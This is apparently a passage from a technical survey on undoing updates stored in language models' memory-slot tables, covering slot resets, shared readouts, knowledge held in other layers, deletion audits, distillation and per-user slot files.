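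This applies to a slot's pretrained content, not to what an update adds. Wu's eight slots were among the busiest in his experiment, and the large patches on them caused most of the early drift.

The gate also varies with context. For the phrase "a good", Chen and colleagues recorded a squared-gate total 57 times as high in one sentence as in another, although the model read the same slot in both. An operator checking for harm should test each affected phrase in several sentences.

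An operator without an exact copy of the old values should look for an approximate one before zeroing anything. Han and colleagues compressed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's tables to two bits per value, from 203 to 51 gigabytes. The PopQA score fell only from 44.2 to 43.7, whereas zeroing the tables lowered it to 20.9. In Chen and colleagues' tests, even a one-bit version lost only 3.9 points. The loss was 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and 1.5 for the most popular, so an approximate copy is least reliable for rare names. Both teams compressed whole tables, so using a compressed copy to restore only a few hundred slots should reduce accuracy much less.

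### Restoring the wrong version

Resetting a slot to an exact copy of an earlier value can do harm if the copy was saved too early. Suppose a slot held 0.4 in the base model, post-training raised it to 0.7, and an unwanted update then added 0.1. If the operator restores the base model's value, the slot ends up 0.3 below the 0.7 it should hold, which is three times the error the update caused. The reset also erases any other wanted updates made to the slot since the base model.

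Old values may also fit a newer network badly. Wu trained one writer on the base version of a small model and another on the post-trained version, then used both with the post-trained model. Compared with an empty memory, the writer trained on the base version lowered the model's loss by 0.0066 per token, and the one trained on the post-trained version lowered it by 0.0363. The first writer also had to process text through a network it had not trained with, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the slot values, but it suggests that memory content made for one version of a model can be much less useful in another.

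Restoring a copy can also put the right values in the wrong rows. If the tokenizer or hash function has changed since the operator made the copy, the same row number may serve different phrases. Wu recommends storing the versions of the backbone, tokenizer and addressing scheme with each patch, along with a checksum to detect corrupted data.

### Resetting after the rest of the model has adapted

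Restoring a slot's correct old value can still do harm if other parts of the model have adapted to the updated value. Suppose a slot holds 1, the readout multiplies it by 1, and ordinary text needs an output of 1. An update raises the slot to 2. Later training leaves the slot at 2 but lowers the readout's multiplier to 0.5, which brings the output back to 1. If the operator then resets the slot to 1, the output falls to 0.5, which is wrong for text the model handled correctly just before the reset.

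Changing one slot would rarely move a shared readout this much, but updating thousands might. Restoring the readout too would fix the mismatch, but would also discard whatever else the readout had learned since.

The nearest evidence comes from recommendation systems, which also keep much of what they learn in large tables. *CPR* (2020) studies training across many machines. When one fails, a method called partial recovery reloads only that machine's part of the model from an older copy, while the others keep their newer parameters. In one example, training continued after several such failures, but its best accuracy stayed far below that of a run without failures.

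This is a harsher test than resetting a few slots, because each failure returns a machine's whole share of the model to an earlier state. *CPR* reports that saving copies more often can reduce the loss of accuracy, since the reloaded part is then more recent. By the same reasoning, an operator should reset slots before training other parts of the model. Earlier work discussed in *CPR* tried to recover the lost accuracy with extra training, but this is not guaranteed to work.

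## Knowledge stored outside the slots, in attention, dense layers and shared projections

Restoring every changed slot does not undo an update that also trained an attention layer or the readout, so the operator should first check which parameters the update trained. A frozen parameter keeps its value, so the update cannot have put new knowledge there.

### Which parameters an update trains

Lin and colleagues used a model that had a memory layer from the start of pretraining, and their updates change only the chosen slot values. Adding memory layers to a finished model takes more stages. Goyal and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both started from Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a conventional model with half a billion parameters. The new memory layers held no learned information, so both teams trained them on general conversations before teaching the model a specific task.

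| Model and stage | Slot values | Keys and readout | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, update | Chosen slots | Frozen | Frozen |
| Goyal and colleagues, recovery | All | Trained | Frozen |
| Goyal and colleagues, sparse finetuning | Chosen slots | Unclear for the keys | Frozen |
| Gupta and colleagues, first stage | All | Trained | Frozen |
| Gupta and colleagues, second stage | Chosen slots | Frozen, except for an output scale in one variant | Frozen |

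Goyal and colleagues describe a gradient mask for the slot values, but one of their diagrams also shows gradients reaching the keys. If the keys did change, the operator would have to restore them too. Goyal and colleagues also tried full finetuning, which changes the dense layers, so resetting slots could not undo it.

In Gupta and colleagues' first stage, the memory layers had about 52 million trainable parameters, of which 44 million were slot values. The other 8 million were in the keys, the query projections and the readout. Restoring the slots after the second stage returns the model to its state at the end of the first stage, not to the original Qwen model.

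Whether an operator can restore the original model depends on how Gupta and colleagues attached the memory. In one design, they added the memory's output to that of an existing feed-forward layer. Zeroing every slot would make the memory's output zero and so restore the original model. In the other, the memory layers replaced three feed-forward layers, and resetting slots cannot recover what those layers contained.

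One variant also trained three extra numbers, one per memory layer, that scale the memory's output. If one of these rose by a fifth during an update, restoring all the slots would still leave that layer's contribution a fifth too strong for every input. These numbers are easy to save, but a backup of the slots would not include them.

A configuration file is not reliable evidence of what a program trained. *Think Twice* reports that the training program for the Metis-1.6 language models never read the optimizer's name from its configuration. A mismatch in parameter names also caused every attention matrix to be trained with AdamW instead of the intended optimizer throughout 805 billion tokens of pretraining, yet the loss curve looked normal. A similar mistake could leave a supposedly frozen layer trainable, so the operator should compare all parameters before and after an update, including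 those outside the slots.

### Training the rest of the network along with the slots

When an update trains the whole network, gradients give a rough estimate of how much of it goes into the slots. For one small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the loss $L$ on the new material changes by

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\left(\lVert g_{\text{slots}}\rVert^2 + \lVert g_{\text{readout}}\rVert^2 + \lVert g_{\text{backbone}}\rVert^2\right),$$

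where each $g$ is the gradient for one part of the model. If the three squared lengths are 3, 1 and 6, the slots account for 30% of the improvement, and resetting them would leave about 70% of it in place. The estimate becomes unreliable over many steps, because the changes in different parts begin to interact, and it does not apply directly to optimizers such as AdamW.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, investigated where a conventional model stores what it learns in full finetuning. Despite the title, their method has nothing to do with Engram's n-gram tables. They finetuned all the parameters of Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors, and then tried to remove a tenth of this material. For each weight matrix $W$, they calculated the part most specific to that tenth:

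$$W^+ = W\,\Sigma^+\left(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-\right)^{\dagger}.$$

Here $\Sigma^+$ summarises the inputs that the matrix receives from the material to be removed, $\Sigma^-$ does the same for the material to be kept, and $\dagger$ denotes a generalised inverse. If inputs in some direction come only from the material to be removed, $W^+$ contains the matrix's full response to that direction. If nine tenths of the inputs' squared size in that direction comes from the material to be kept, $W^+$ contains only a tenth of the response. Kwon and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of $W^+$ from $W$.

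Relative to $W$, this part was largest in the query, key and gate projection matrices. The query and key projections determine which earlier tokens an attention layer uses, and the gate projection scales the signals inside a dense feed-forward layer. Kwon and colleagues tested how much these matrices matter by editing different groups of matrices.

| Matrices edited | Overall score | Forgetting | General ability | Privacy | Memorised text left |
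|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.819 | 0.963 | 0.926 | 0.645 | 0.028 |
| Query, key and gate | 0.819 | 0.930 | 0.928 | 0.661 | 0.076 |
| Query and key | 0.510 | 0.715 | 0.590 | 0.359 | 0.554 |
| All except query, key and gate | 0.238 | 0.663 | 0.968 | 0.099 | 0.505 |

The privacy score is high when an observer cannot tell from the model's outputs that it trained on the removed material. In the last column, 0 means the result matches that of a model that never saw the material, and 1 means it matches that of the finetuned model before removal.

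Kwon and colleagues conclude that the unwanted memory is in the query, key and gate projections, because removal failed when those projections were not edited. The detailed scores support a weaker conclusion, since editing only the other matrices still removed about half of the memorised text, slightly more than editing the query and key projections alone. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which a single low value pulls down, and most of its fall to 0.238 comes from the privacy score.

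The method also edits a matrix more strongly when $W^+$ is large relative to $W$. Excluding the query, key and gate projections therefore probably left mostly weak edits, which could explain part of the failure.

The experiment suggests that full finetuning stores new facts across both attention and dense layers. It tested whether editing those layers removed the facts, but it could not test a slot reset because the model had no memory slots. If a model with slots learned the same material with all its parameters trainable, the slots might store some of it, but resetting them would leave the attention and dense layers unchanged.

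A model may also learn to store almost nothing useful in its slots. This happened in the Metis-1.6 models, whose memory gates almost closed during training. When the developer deleted the larger model's 1.77 billion memory parameters, its loss on a sample of post-training text fell slightly, from 1.1844 to 1.1838. The most likely next token stayed the same at 97.65% of positions, so the deletion changed some predictions without making them worse on average.

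*Think Twice* suggests two reasons but tests neither separately. Earlier layers had already combined each token with its neighbours, so the memory may have been redundant. Each table also had only about 1.7 million slots, so common and rare n-grams often shared a slot, which made the retrieved values noisy.

A nearly closed gate also makes it harder for later updates to use the memory. The model adds the retrieved vector $m$ to the hidden state $h$ after multiplying it by the gate value $g$:

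$$\tilde h = h + g\,m, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = g\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde h}.$$

This treats the gate as fixed. At one point where the memory entered the larger model, $g$ averaged about 0.0004, so the slots received a training signal 2,500 times weaker than they would through a fully open gate. Adaptive optimizers can compensate by taking larger steps, but the gate still shrinks the effect of those steps on the hidden state. If an operator updated all of this model's parameters, nearly all the new knowledge would probably end up outside the memory, and resetting the slots would remove very little of it.

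### Changes to the readout

All slots share the readout, so changing it can affect the model's predictions even on text that uses none of the changed slots. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Writability and the Pathway*, compared updates that changed only slots with updates that also changed the shared projections. They attached two n-gram memory modules to GPT-2, a small, older language model, froze GPT-2's own parameters, and taught the modules 50 invented facts, such as "Altherion was founded in the year 1380".

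In two of the four versions, training could change only the 15,640 slots that the model read while processing the training sentences, which hold about 500,000 numbers. In the other two, it could also change 2.4 million numbers in the shared projections. One version in each pair used anchoring, which penalizes changes to the modules' output on ordinary Wikipedia text. Gao and colleagues ran every version three times, with the facts in a different random order each time.

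The readout resembles Engram's, without the rescaling and the convolution, but adds the constant vectors $b_K$ and $b_V$:

$$k = W_K e + b_K, \qquad v = W_V e + b_V, \qquad c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{k^{\top}h}{\sqrt{768}}\right) v.$$

As before, $e$ holds the retrieved slots, and the module adds $c$ to the hidden state $h$. The shared projections include the constants as well as $W_K$ and $W_V$. The table shows averages over the three runs.

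| Result | Slots only | Slots only, anchored | Slots and projections | Slots and projections, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained sentences completed correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers to new questions that contain the target | 5.3% | 5.3% | 28.7% | 22.0% |
| Answers to new questions that match the target exactly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers about untaught subjects that contain a wrong taught target | 4.0% | 4.0% | 31.3% | 22.0% |
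| Drift on ordinary text (nats per token) | 0.0017 | 0.0008 | 0.0095 | 0.0039 |
| Increase in perplexity | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.34% | 0.21% |

Changing slots was enough to reproduce every trained sentence, but it rarely helped with new questions, such as "In what year was Altherion founded?" This may be because the update could change all the slots that the model reads just before it answers in the trained sentences, but none of those it reads at that point in the new questions, which end with "Answer:". The model could still read changed slots earlier in a question, for example at the name, but new projections affect the memory's output at every position.

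The strict scores of zero partly reflect the format of the answers. When Gao and colleagues gave an unmodified GPT-2 the correct fact in its prompt, only 2 of its 50 answers matched the target exactly, although 49 contained it.

But the 28.7% figure does not show that the model learned that share of the facts in a usable form, because always giving the most common answer to each type of question, regardless of the subject, would match 38% of the targets. With the projections trained and no anchoring, the model also incorrectly answered with a taught target for 31.3% of untaught subjects. The projections may therefore have learned mainly to produce the kinds of answers that appeared in training.

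Some evidence suggests that they learned more than this. Thirteen of the taught facts had targets that were not correct for any untaught subject. The slots-only versions produced none of these targets when answering the new questions, while the versions with trained projections produced four in every run. But the sample is small, and a target can appear in an otherwise wrong answer.

Gao and colleagues did not test undoing any of these updates, but the equations show what a slot reset would leave. Suppose the update changes the slots by $\Delta e$, the matrix $W_V$ by $\Delta W$ and the constant $b_V$ by $\Delta b$. After the operator restores the slots,

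$$v = W_V e + b_V + (\Delta W\,e + \Delta b).$$

The part in brackets remains, and it affects every input, including text for which the model never read a changed slot. Zeroing the slots would not remove it completely, because $\Delta b$ does not depend on them. Any changes to $W_K$ and $b_K$, which control the gate, would also remain.

This small example leaves out the gate and the constants, and the readout multiplies each slot by a shared weight. An update raises this weight from 1 to 1.5 and raises one slot from 0.2 to 0.4. An unrelated slot stays at 0.8.

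| Slot | Output before the update | Output after the update | Output after restoring the changed slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed slot | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Unrelated slot | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The reset removes most of the effect on the changed slot and none on the unrelated one. Restoring the shared weight would correct both. But if a later update had trained other slots to work with a weight of 1.5, restoring it would reduce their output by a third. All updates that train the readout overlap, even if they have no slots in common.

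Gao and colleagues measured drift as the average KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after the update. Without anchoring, drift was almost six times as large when the projections changed as when only the slots did. Restoring the slots exactly would remove all the drift in the slots-only versions, because nothing else changed. Some drift would probably remain in the other versions, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the projections from that of the slots. Anchoring more than halved the drift, but resetting the slots still would not undo the changes to the projections.

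The projections in these modules started with random values, so they may have needed more training than the readout of a pretrained memory. Gao and colleagues also changed only slots in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a pretrained readout. In 132 separate trials, they made a chosen token the model's top prediction after a given prompt, although it was already the top prediction in 39 of them. They restored the slots after each trial but did not report testing the restored model. The trials show that an update can change a model's next token without training the readout, but not that the model would use the new information in other questions.

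### Facts the backbone already holds or can infer

A model can give the same answer after a reset because its backbone could already produce that answer before the update. Suppose an update stores in the slots the fact that Montesquieu's native language was French, and the operator later resets those slots. The model will probably still answer "French", either because it learned the fact in pretraining or because it can infer it from other facts about Montesquieu. This still counts as a clean rollback, because a model that never had the update would give the same answer. An operator who needs to erase the information completely, for example because it is private, must also remove it from the backbone.

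Ordinary pretraining encourages this duplication because the backbone and the slots learn from the same text. This may help explain why Cheng and colleagues' model could still answer some factual questions when Engram was suppressed.

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to keep facts out of the models' weights by training the models to look them up in an external database. They used a language model to find facts in about three billion tokens of Wikipedia text and insert a database lookup before each one. This produced 54.6 million database entries, each with a subject, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and August 15, 1769.

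During pretraining, the new model learned to write the lookup request but not to predict the value that came back. If $R$ is the set of positions occupied by retrieved values, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin R} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Leaving out the positions in $R$ means the model can read a retrieved date and use it in later text, but training never rewards the model for producing the date from its own parameters.

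Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether deleting database entries makes such a model forget. They used Zhao and colleagues' model with 382 million parameters and compared its answers under three conditions:

- FULL. The fact is in the database and the model can look it up.
- DEL-ON. The fact is gone, along with versions of it under other names, but the model can still use the rest of the database.
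- DEL-OFF. The fact is gone and lookups are disabled, so any correct answer must come from the model's parameters or the prompt.

Because the 12,228 deletion tests covered 13 databases and six styles of prompt, many facts appeared in several tests. In the DEL-OFF condition, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of tests, or about 13 times. This result directly measures removal from an external database rather than from memory slots.

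The model's small size does not fully explain the low rate. Zhao and colleagues trained a conventional model of the same size on the same Wikipedia text, without lookups. When that model was tested on completing factual statements, the correct word was among its top five predictions in 52% of cases. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different facts and scoring methods, but it suggests that a model this small can store many facts when training does not discourage it from doing so.

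The audit may still underestimate what the parameters contain. When lookups are disabled, the model receives "unknown", which may discourage it from answering from its own knowledge. Raeesi and Roed also used ordinary prompts and did not search, as Baser and colleagues did with edited models, for a special prefix that might bring the deleted facts back. Even with the full database, the model gave the exact answer in only about 33–46% of tests, depending on the type of database, so it would have missed many facts anyway.

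The model recovered more deleted answers from other database entries. In the DEL-ON condition, it was correct in 0.7% of tests with Zhao and colleagues' original database and 13.6% with databases to which Raeesi and Roed had added related entries with the same answer. For example, after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model could find Washington, D.C. in an entry for the seat of the US government.

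Related knowledge could have the same effect in a model with memory slots. Suppose an operator resets the slots for Darrieux's false mother tongue, but another update has taught the model that she grew up in London. The model might infer that she spoke English. If the operator wants to keep the London update, the rollback can still be clean despite this answer, because the reference model would contain that update too. If both statements came from the same unreliable source, the operator should withdraw both.

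### Copies made before the reset

Some systems deliberately move knowledge from a removable store into a model's other parameters. *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) describes write-back, a procedure that finetunes a model on facts from an external memory. The system deletes a fact from that memory only after the model answers enough questions about it without looking it up. After that, an operator who wants to withdraw the fact has to change the model itself.

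*Cortex* (2026) turns behaviour that a model picks up from its prompt into changes to feed-forward layers. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) transfers knowledge from one set of parameters to a larger one. A similar transfer out of memory slots would leave a copy that resetting the slots could not remove, though neither procedure was a test of slot rollback.

Copies can also arise unintentionally when developers train a model on another model's outputs. If the edited model writes that Darrieux's mother tongue was English, and developers train a new model on that text, resetting the edited model's slots changes neither the text nor the new model. The edited model could also relearn the false fact if its developers later trained it on text it had written before the reset. This is an inference from how training works, not a result measured in models with memory slots.

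In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, and experiments with it give some idea of how easily facts spread. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, used tables of random digits as facts, so that a student could not work out missing entries from the others. They gave the teacher five tables the student had never seen. The student wrote its own answers and learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token.

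Averaged over four models, the student answered 13.12% of single questions about the new tables correctly, compared with 0.03% when the teacher had no extra facts. On chains of questions that used a new table at every step, it scored 0.54%. The transfer varied between models and reached 32.95% in Gemma-2-2B.

The result depends strongly on how training measures the difference between the two models. Tang and Yang's main experiments used the reverse KL divergence, but transfer improved substantially when they used the forward version:

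$$\text{reverse: } \sum_y p_S(y)\log\frac{p_S(y)}{p_T(y)}, \qquad \text{forward: } \sum_y p_T(y)\log\frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}.$$

Here $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for a next token $y$. The reverse version weights the sum by the student's probabilities, so a token to which the student assigns very low probability has little influence.

For example, suppose an edited teacher gives "English" a probability of 0.9 and "French" 0.1, while the student gives "English" 0.001 and "French" 0.999. The gradient that raises the student's score for "English" is 0.009 with reverse KL and 0.899 with forward KL, which is about a hundred times as large.

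Ordinary training on text sampled from a teacher has, on average, the same gradient as forward KL. The low transfer rate with reverse KL is therefore little reassurance if developers trained a new model directly on the edited model's text.

The training signal from distillation also depends on the teacher's confidence. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026), the signal was only about half as strong as in ordinary next-token training for the facts on which the teacher was least certain. A false fact introduced by an edit would probably transfer more easily if the edited model assigns it a high probability than if the model makes it only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

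Developers can limit the spread of an unwanted update's effects by recording which model version produced each piece of training text and discarding text from versions with that update. If another model has already trained on that text, they must check that model separately, because the saved slot values apply only to the model that received the original update.

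## Ways to keep updates removable, and what they cost

An operator who expects to withdraw some updates can take precautions when making them. Steering changes away from heavily used slots limits the damage from a faulty reset. Storing each change separately lets the operator delete one without disturbing the rest, and training only the slots leaves the readout and backbone unchanged. With these precautions, the model may learn less, or the operator may have to store more data or repeat part of the training.

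### Choosing slots that ordinary text seldom reads

Lin and colleagues designed sparse memory finetuning to reduce forgetting, the loss of old knowledge when a model learns something new. They used it to teach a model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, then tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. The model's F1 score, which measures word overlap between its answers and the correct ones, fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when a model learned the facts through full finetuning, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

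Part of LoRA's forgetting comes from the optimizer. The 71% loss was measured with AdamW, while sparse memory finetuning used plain gradient descent. When Lin and colleagues trained LoRA with plain gradient descent too, its best run reached an F1 of 0.58 on the new facts and 0.09 on NaturalQuestions. Runs that learned almost nothing scored 0.14 on NaturalQuestions, so LoRA lost about a third. It also learned less than sparse memory finetuning, which passed 0.7 on the new facts. Full finetuning with plain gradient descent reached 0.65 on the new facts but still lost nearly all of its NaturalQuestions score, which fell to 0.01.

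How slots are ranked helps keep forgetting low. Lin and colleagues compared their TF-IDF score with a simpler ranking that counts how often each slot is read in the new material and ignores ordinary text. With enough trainable slots, the model learned about as much with either ranking but forgot more with the simpler one. With only 50 trainable slots per batch, it also learned less with the simpler ranking. Training every slot the model read did not increase learning and caused more forgetting.

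Ranking slots against NaturalQuestions protected performance on that benchmark about as well as ranking them against web text did. But the ranking protects slots read in many background batches, so it treats a slot that matters for only one question as almost unused. Lin and colleagues suggest that full protection might require giving more weight to any slot read at all in the background text. For now, rare facts remain the most exposed to both updates and faulty resets.

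Low forgetting doesn't show that an update will be easy to remove. A run with almost no forgetting can still leave many facts sharing the same slots, so that nobody can remove one fact without affecting others. Full finetuning caused the most forgetting in these experiments, but an operator with a saved copy of the old model could undo the whole run exactly. Avoiding busy slots only limits the damage when a reset is inexact.

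### A replication with a smaller gain

Gupta and colleagues repeated this comparison with their small Qwen model. After training it on medical exam questions, they tested it on 1,000 others with four choices each, as well as on trivia questions and Wikipedia text. The table shows averages over several runs.

| Method | Medical exam | Trivia | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
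| Memory added, KL rule | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| Memory added, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 25.5% | 12.8 |
| Memory in place of dense layers, KL rule | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full finetuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The best low-forgetting version gained 2.5 points on the exam, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full finetuning. With the TF-IDF ranking, the gain was only 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs. The replication therefore confirms that sparse memory finetuning causes little forgetting, but not that it learns as much as the alternatives. Lin and colleagues' model had a memory layer throughout pretraining, which may explain some of the difference.

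The added memory also made the model about 10.5% larger. Replacing three dense layers with memory reduced the increase to 2.6%, but those versions lost 5 to 8 points on trivia. Much of that loss may have come from replacing the layers rather than from the medical training. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two stages.

The KL rule in the table is another way of ranking slots, which Goyal and colleagues introduced. In Gupta and colleagues' version, leaving out small constants, the score is

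$$\mathrm{score}_i = p_i \log\frac{p_i}{b_i},$$

where $p_i$ is slot $i$'s share of the reads in the new batch and $b_i$ is its share in background text. Unlike TF-IDF, it takes account of how often background text reads a slot, not just how many batches read it.

The KL rule can choose different slots from TF-IDF. In the TF-IDF example, two slots received 40 and 5 of a batch's 1,000 reads. If the first accounts for 1% of background reads and the second for 0.001%, their KL scores are $0.04 \times \log 4$, or 0.055, and $0.005 \times \log 500$, or 0.031. The KL rule therefore ranks the first slot higher, whereas TF-IDF gave the second a far higher score.

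Gupta and colleagues suggest that the KL rule keeps choosing the same heavily read slots, which could explain why it preserved less trivia knowledge than TF-IDF. If so, successive updates would also overlap more, making a single update harder to withdraw. They did not measure the overlap. The evidence on forgetting is mixed, since the KL rule usually gave slightly better perplexity. In Goyal and colleagues' earlier tests, TF-IDF preserved more when the model learned trivia facts, while the KL rule did better on another set of factual questions. TF-IDF looks like the safer choice for an operator who cares mainly about removal.

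### Penalizing changes to shared slots

Instead of excluding busy slots, an operator can allow them to change but make large changes costly. Cai and colleagues do this through the penalty on each n-gram in their joint solution:

$$\lambda_j = 0.05\,w_j + 0.01 .$$

For a rare phrase, the weight $w_j$ is 8 if the phrase has two tokens, 2 if it has three and 1 if it has four. The weight rises with the phrase's frequency on Wikipedia, up to a maximum of 64.

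The earlier example of a two-token name in five wordings shows the effect. All five wordings share the two-token run, but each has its own longer runs. The table shows how much of the desired change each slot provides when the longer runs are rare.

| Setting | Two-token run | Three-token run | Four-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for reuse | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| Penalty, rare name | 31% | 23% | 43% |
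| Penalty, very common pair of tokens | 6% | 32% | 59% |

The penalty moves most of the change out of the shared slot, which is the one the model is most likely to read when processing other text, so resetting only that slot removes less of the change. Without the penalty, this reset would leave 29% of the desired change active in the original wordings. With it, 66% would remain for the rare name and 91% for the common pair. An operator who uses the penalty therefore needs a complete list of the changed slots.

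The penalty could also make edits carry over less well to new wordings, because a wording that shares only the common pair would receive just 6% of the change. But after 2,000 CounterFact edits, Cai and colleagues found that success on unseen paraphrases was 97.0% with the penalty and 96.5% without it.

But the benefit was also small. Specificity was 85.2% with the penalty and 84.7% without, a difference of about 100 of 20,000 answers. The 95% confidence intervals, about ±0.9 points each, overlap widely. Both versions answered the same prompts, so a paired comparison might detect a smaller difference, but Cai and colleagues report only the separate intervals. Doubling the strength of the penalty left specificity at 85.2%.

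In the tests that added single tokens, excluding the busiest slots altogether had a much larger effect. An operator should therefore first decide which slots no update may change, then use penalties as a refinement.

### Storing changes apart from the table

Cai and colleagues store their changes apart from the pretrained n-gram tables, so an operator can remove all of them without a backup. The 22,778 changes from 5,000 edits take about 140 megabytes, compared with about 63 gigabytes for the pretrained tables. This estimate assumes that each change has 3,072 numbers, the width of the model's token embeddings, at two bytes per number.

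Keeping a separate record for each edit would take little extra space, about 29 kilobytes for an average fact, but the changes within a batch would still depend on each other.

Solving for each part independently would make the records easier to separate, but it can make edits less successful. When Cai and colleagues solved for each wording on its own, success on the ZsRE edit prompts fell from 97.3% to 57.4%. That test separated even the wordings of a single fact, so separating only the facts would probably reduce success less.

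### Giving each user a separate set of slots

A service that remembers facts about many people can naturally divide its updates by user. *User as Engram* keeps a small file of slot values for each user. When a request arrives, the server saves the original values at that user's addresses, writes the user's values into the table, runs the model and puts the originals back. The operator can therefore remove everything stored about one user by deleting that user's file.

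The swap is quick and needs little storage. In one test, writing the slots and restoring them each took about 2 milliseconds of a 23-millisecond request. A hundred facts occupy 88 kilobytes, compared with 14.2 megabytes for a LoRA adapter trained for one user. But the server handles only one user at a time. Handling several users' requests together would require separate lookups for each user, and *User as Engram* does not measure how fast that would be.

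The slots also had very little effect on other text. *User as Engram* compared slot changes with LoRA adapters trained on the same facts for 20 simulated users. Loss on unrelated text started at about 0.73 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It rose by 0.00005 with the slots and by 1.784 with the adapters. This difference in side effects matters while the facts are active but has little bearing on removal, because an operator can detach a LoRA adapter as easily as a file of slot values, and either way the original model returns.

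#### When users share the same phrases

*User as Engram* also claims that different users' facts occupy disjoint slots, so many users can share one table. Its evidence is an audit of 100 simulated users with 30 facts each, in which pairs of users overlapped by only 4.5%. But the audit covered words that distinguish one user from another, such as "Patel" or "Portland". The method writes a fact to the slots for the words that precede the answer, such as "My favorite spice is", and those words can be the same for everyone.

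Whether two sets of facts use separate slots depends on their phrases, not on which users they belong to. In a direct test, the model recalled 66% of one user's facts when the table held only those facts. Adding two sets of company facts, which used different phrases, left that recall at 64%. Adding a second user's facts, which used the same phrases as the first user's, reduced recall of the first user's facts to 8%, while the model recalled 67% of the second user's.

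Storing every user's changes in one table also risks leaking one user's answers to another. With a shared table, 46% of test questions put to one user's model produced another user's answer. With separate files, 6.1% did (7 of 114), and *User as Engram* attributes these to users who happened to share an answer, such as the same favourite spice.

Adding a user's identity to the hash function, a technique called salting, sends the same phrase to different slots for different users. In tests, salting reduced the leak to between 0% and 0.5%. But recall was only 46% for ten users with 30 facts each, and 34.5% for 30 users with 100 facts each, even with extra optimization. The salted addresses lead to slots that the model did not learn to associate with those phrases, so its gate opens less readily. Separate files avoid this problem because they keep the ordinary addresses.

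#### Many facts about one person

Separate files prevent interference between users, but one user's facts can still interfere with each other. In a 625-million-parameter model, *User as Engram* reports recall of at least 98% for up to 1,000 facts when each fact had its own values and was active without the others. When all the facts were active together, recall was 67% for 100 facts and about 35% for 1,000, despite joint optimization.

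Loading only the facts relevant to a question would reduce this interference and keep each fact removable. The system would then need a reliable way to choose them. *User as Engram* proposes a small classifier but does not test one.

Covering more wordings of a fact makes it more work to write and to remove. In one test, facts written for a single phrase worked for half of the 20 wordings. Writing each fact for all five of its wordings raised this to 100% but took five times the work per fact. Each phrase uses about 16 slots, so a fact can occupy up to about 80, and the operator must reset all of them to remove it.

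### One module for each document or edit

Some methods separate updates more finely by putting them in add-on modules instead of a shared table. In *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs*, Grimes, Kuo and colleagues confine what a model learns from each training sequence to a small set of parameters. An operator can then remove any combination of documents at once. The system can also leave out a document for one query while using it for another in the same batch.

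Grimes and colleagues report strong removal results on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. This is direct evidence of removal, but it comes from adapters built for that purpose, not from the memory tables of a pretrained model.

SoLA, the method in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, gives each edit its own module and key, both of which stay fixed after training. SoLA compares the hidden state of the input's last token with the stored keys and activates the module with the nearest key if the distance is below 0.01.

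Freezing the keys is important. An earlier method, MELO, groups edits into clusters and moves the cluster centres as new edits arrive. In experiments, the more times the centres moved, the more inputs activated the wrong module. An operator could then delete the module assigned to an edit and find that some of that edit's inputs had been using a different module.

The evidence for SoLA's rollback is very limited, however, because the test used only five questions and removed four of the edits. The researchers did not report testing other wordings of the questions after the deletions or removing edits from a collection of thousands.

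A module trained on several examples has a key for each, so if an operator deletes only one key, the others may still activate the module. Deleting all the keys is enough to correct a false answer, but it leaves the module's weights in storage. An operator who has to erase private information should delete the weights as well.

Separate modules need more storage as edits accumulate, and every input requires a search through the keys. Keeping modules separate also does not guarantee that an edit works. SoLA's average F1 on edited ZsRE questions was 0.73, only slightly above the 0.72 of MELO, which reuses its modules.

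### Confining what a model learns to removable parameters

Training only the slots keeps new knowledge out of the readout and backbone, but it can limit what the model learns. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, slots-only updates taught the model to complete every training sentence but rarely helped it answer new questions.

Training even a few shared parameters can raise accuracy on one test and lower it on another. When Gupta and colleagues also trained the three numbers that scale the memory's output, accuracy on the medical exam rose from 34.6% to 36.9% with TF-IDF ranking, but trivia accuracy fell by 1.0 point. With the KL rule, exam accuracy rose from 36.9% to 37.8%, and trivia accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

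An operator can avoid having to undo changes to shared parameters by training them on different data from the updates that may need to be removed. *User as Engram* trains a shared LoRA adapter on ten users' facts and questions to teach the model how to reason from facts about a person. It then freezes the adapter and stores facts about 20 other users in slots. With slots alone, the model answered 23% of the questions that required some reasoning about those users. Adding the shared adapter raised this to 44%, while using a separate LoRA adapter for each user gave 6%.

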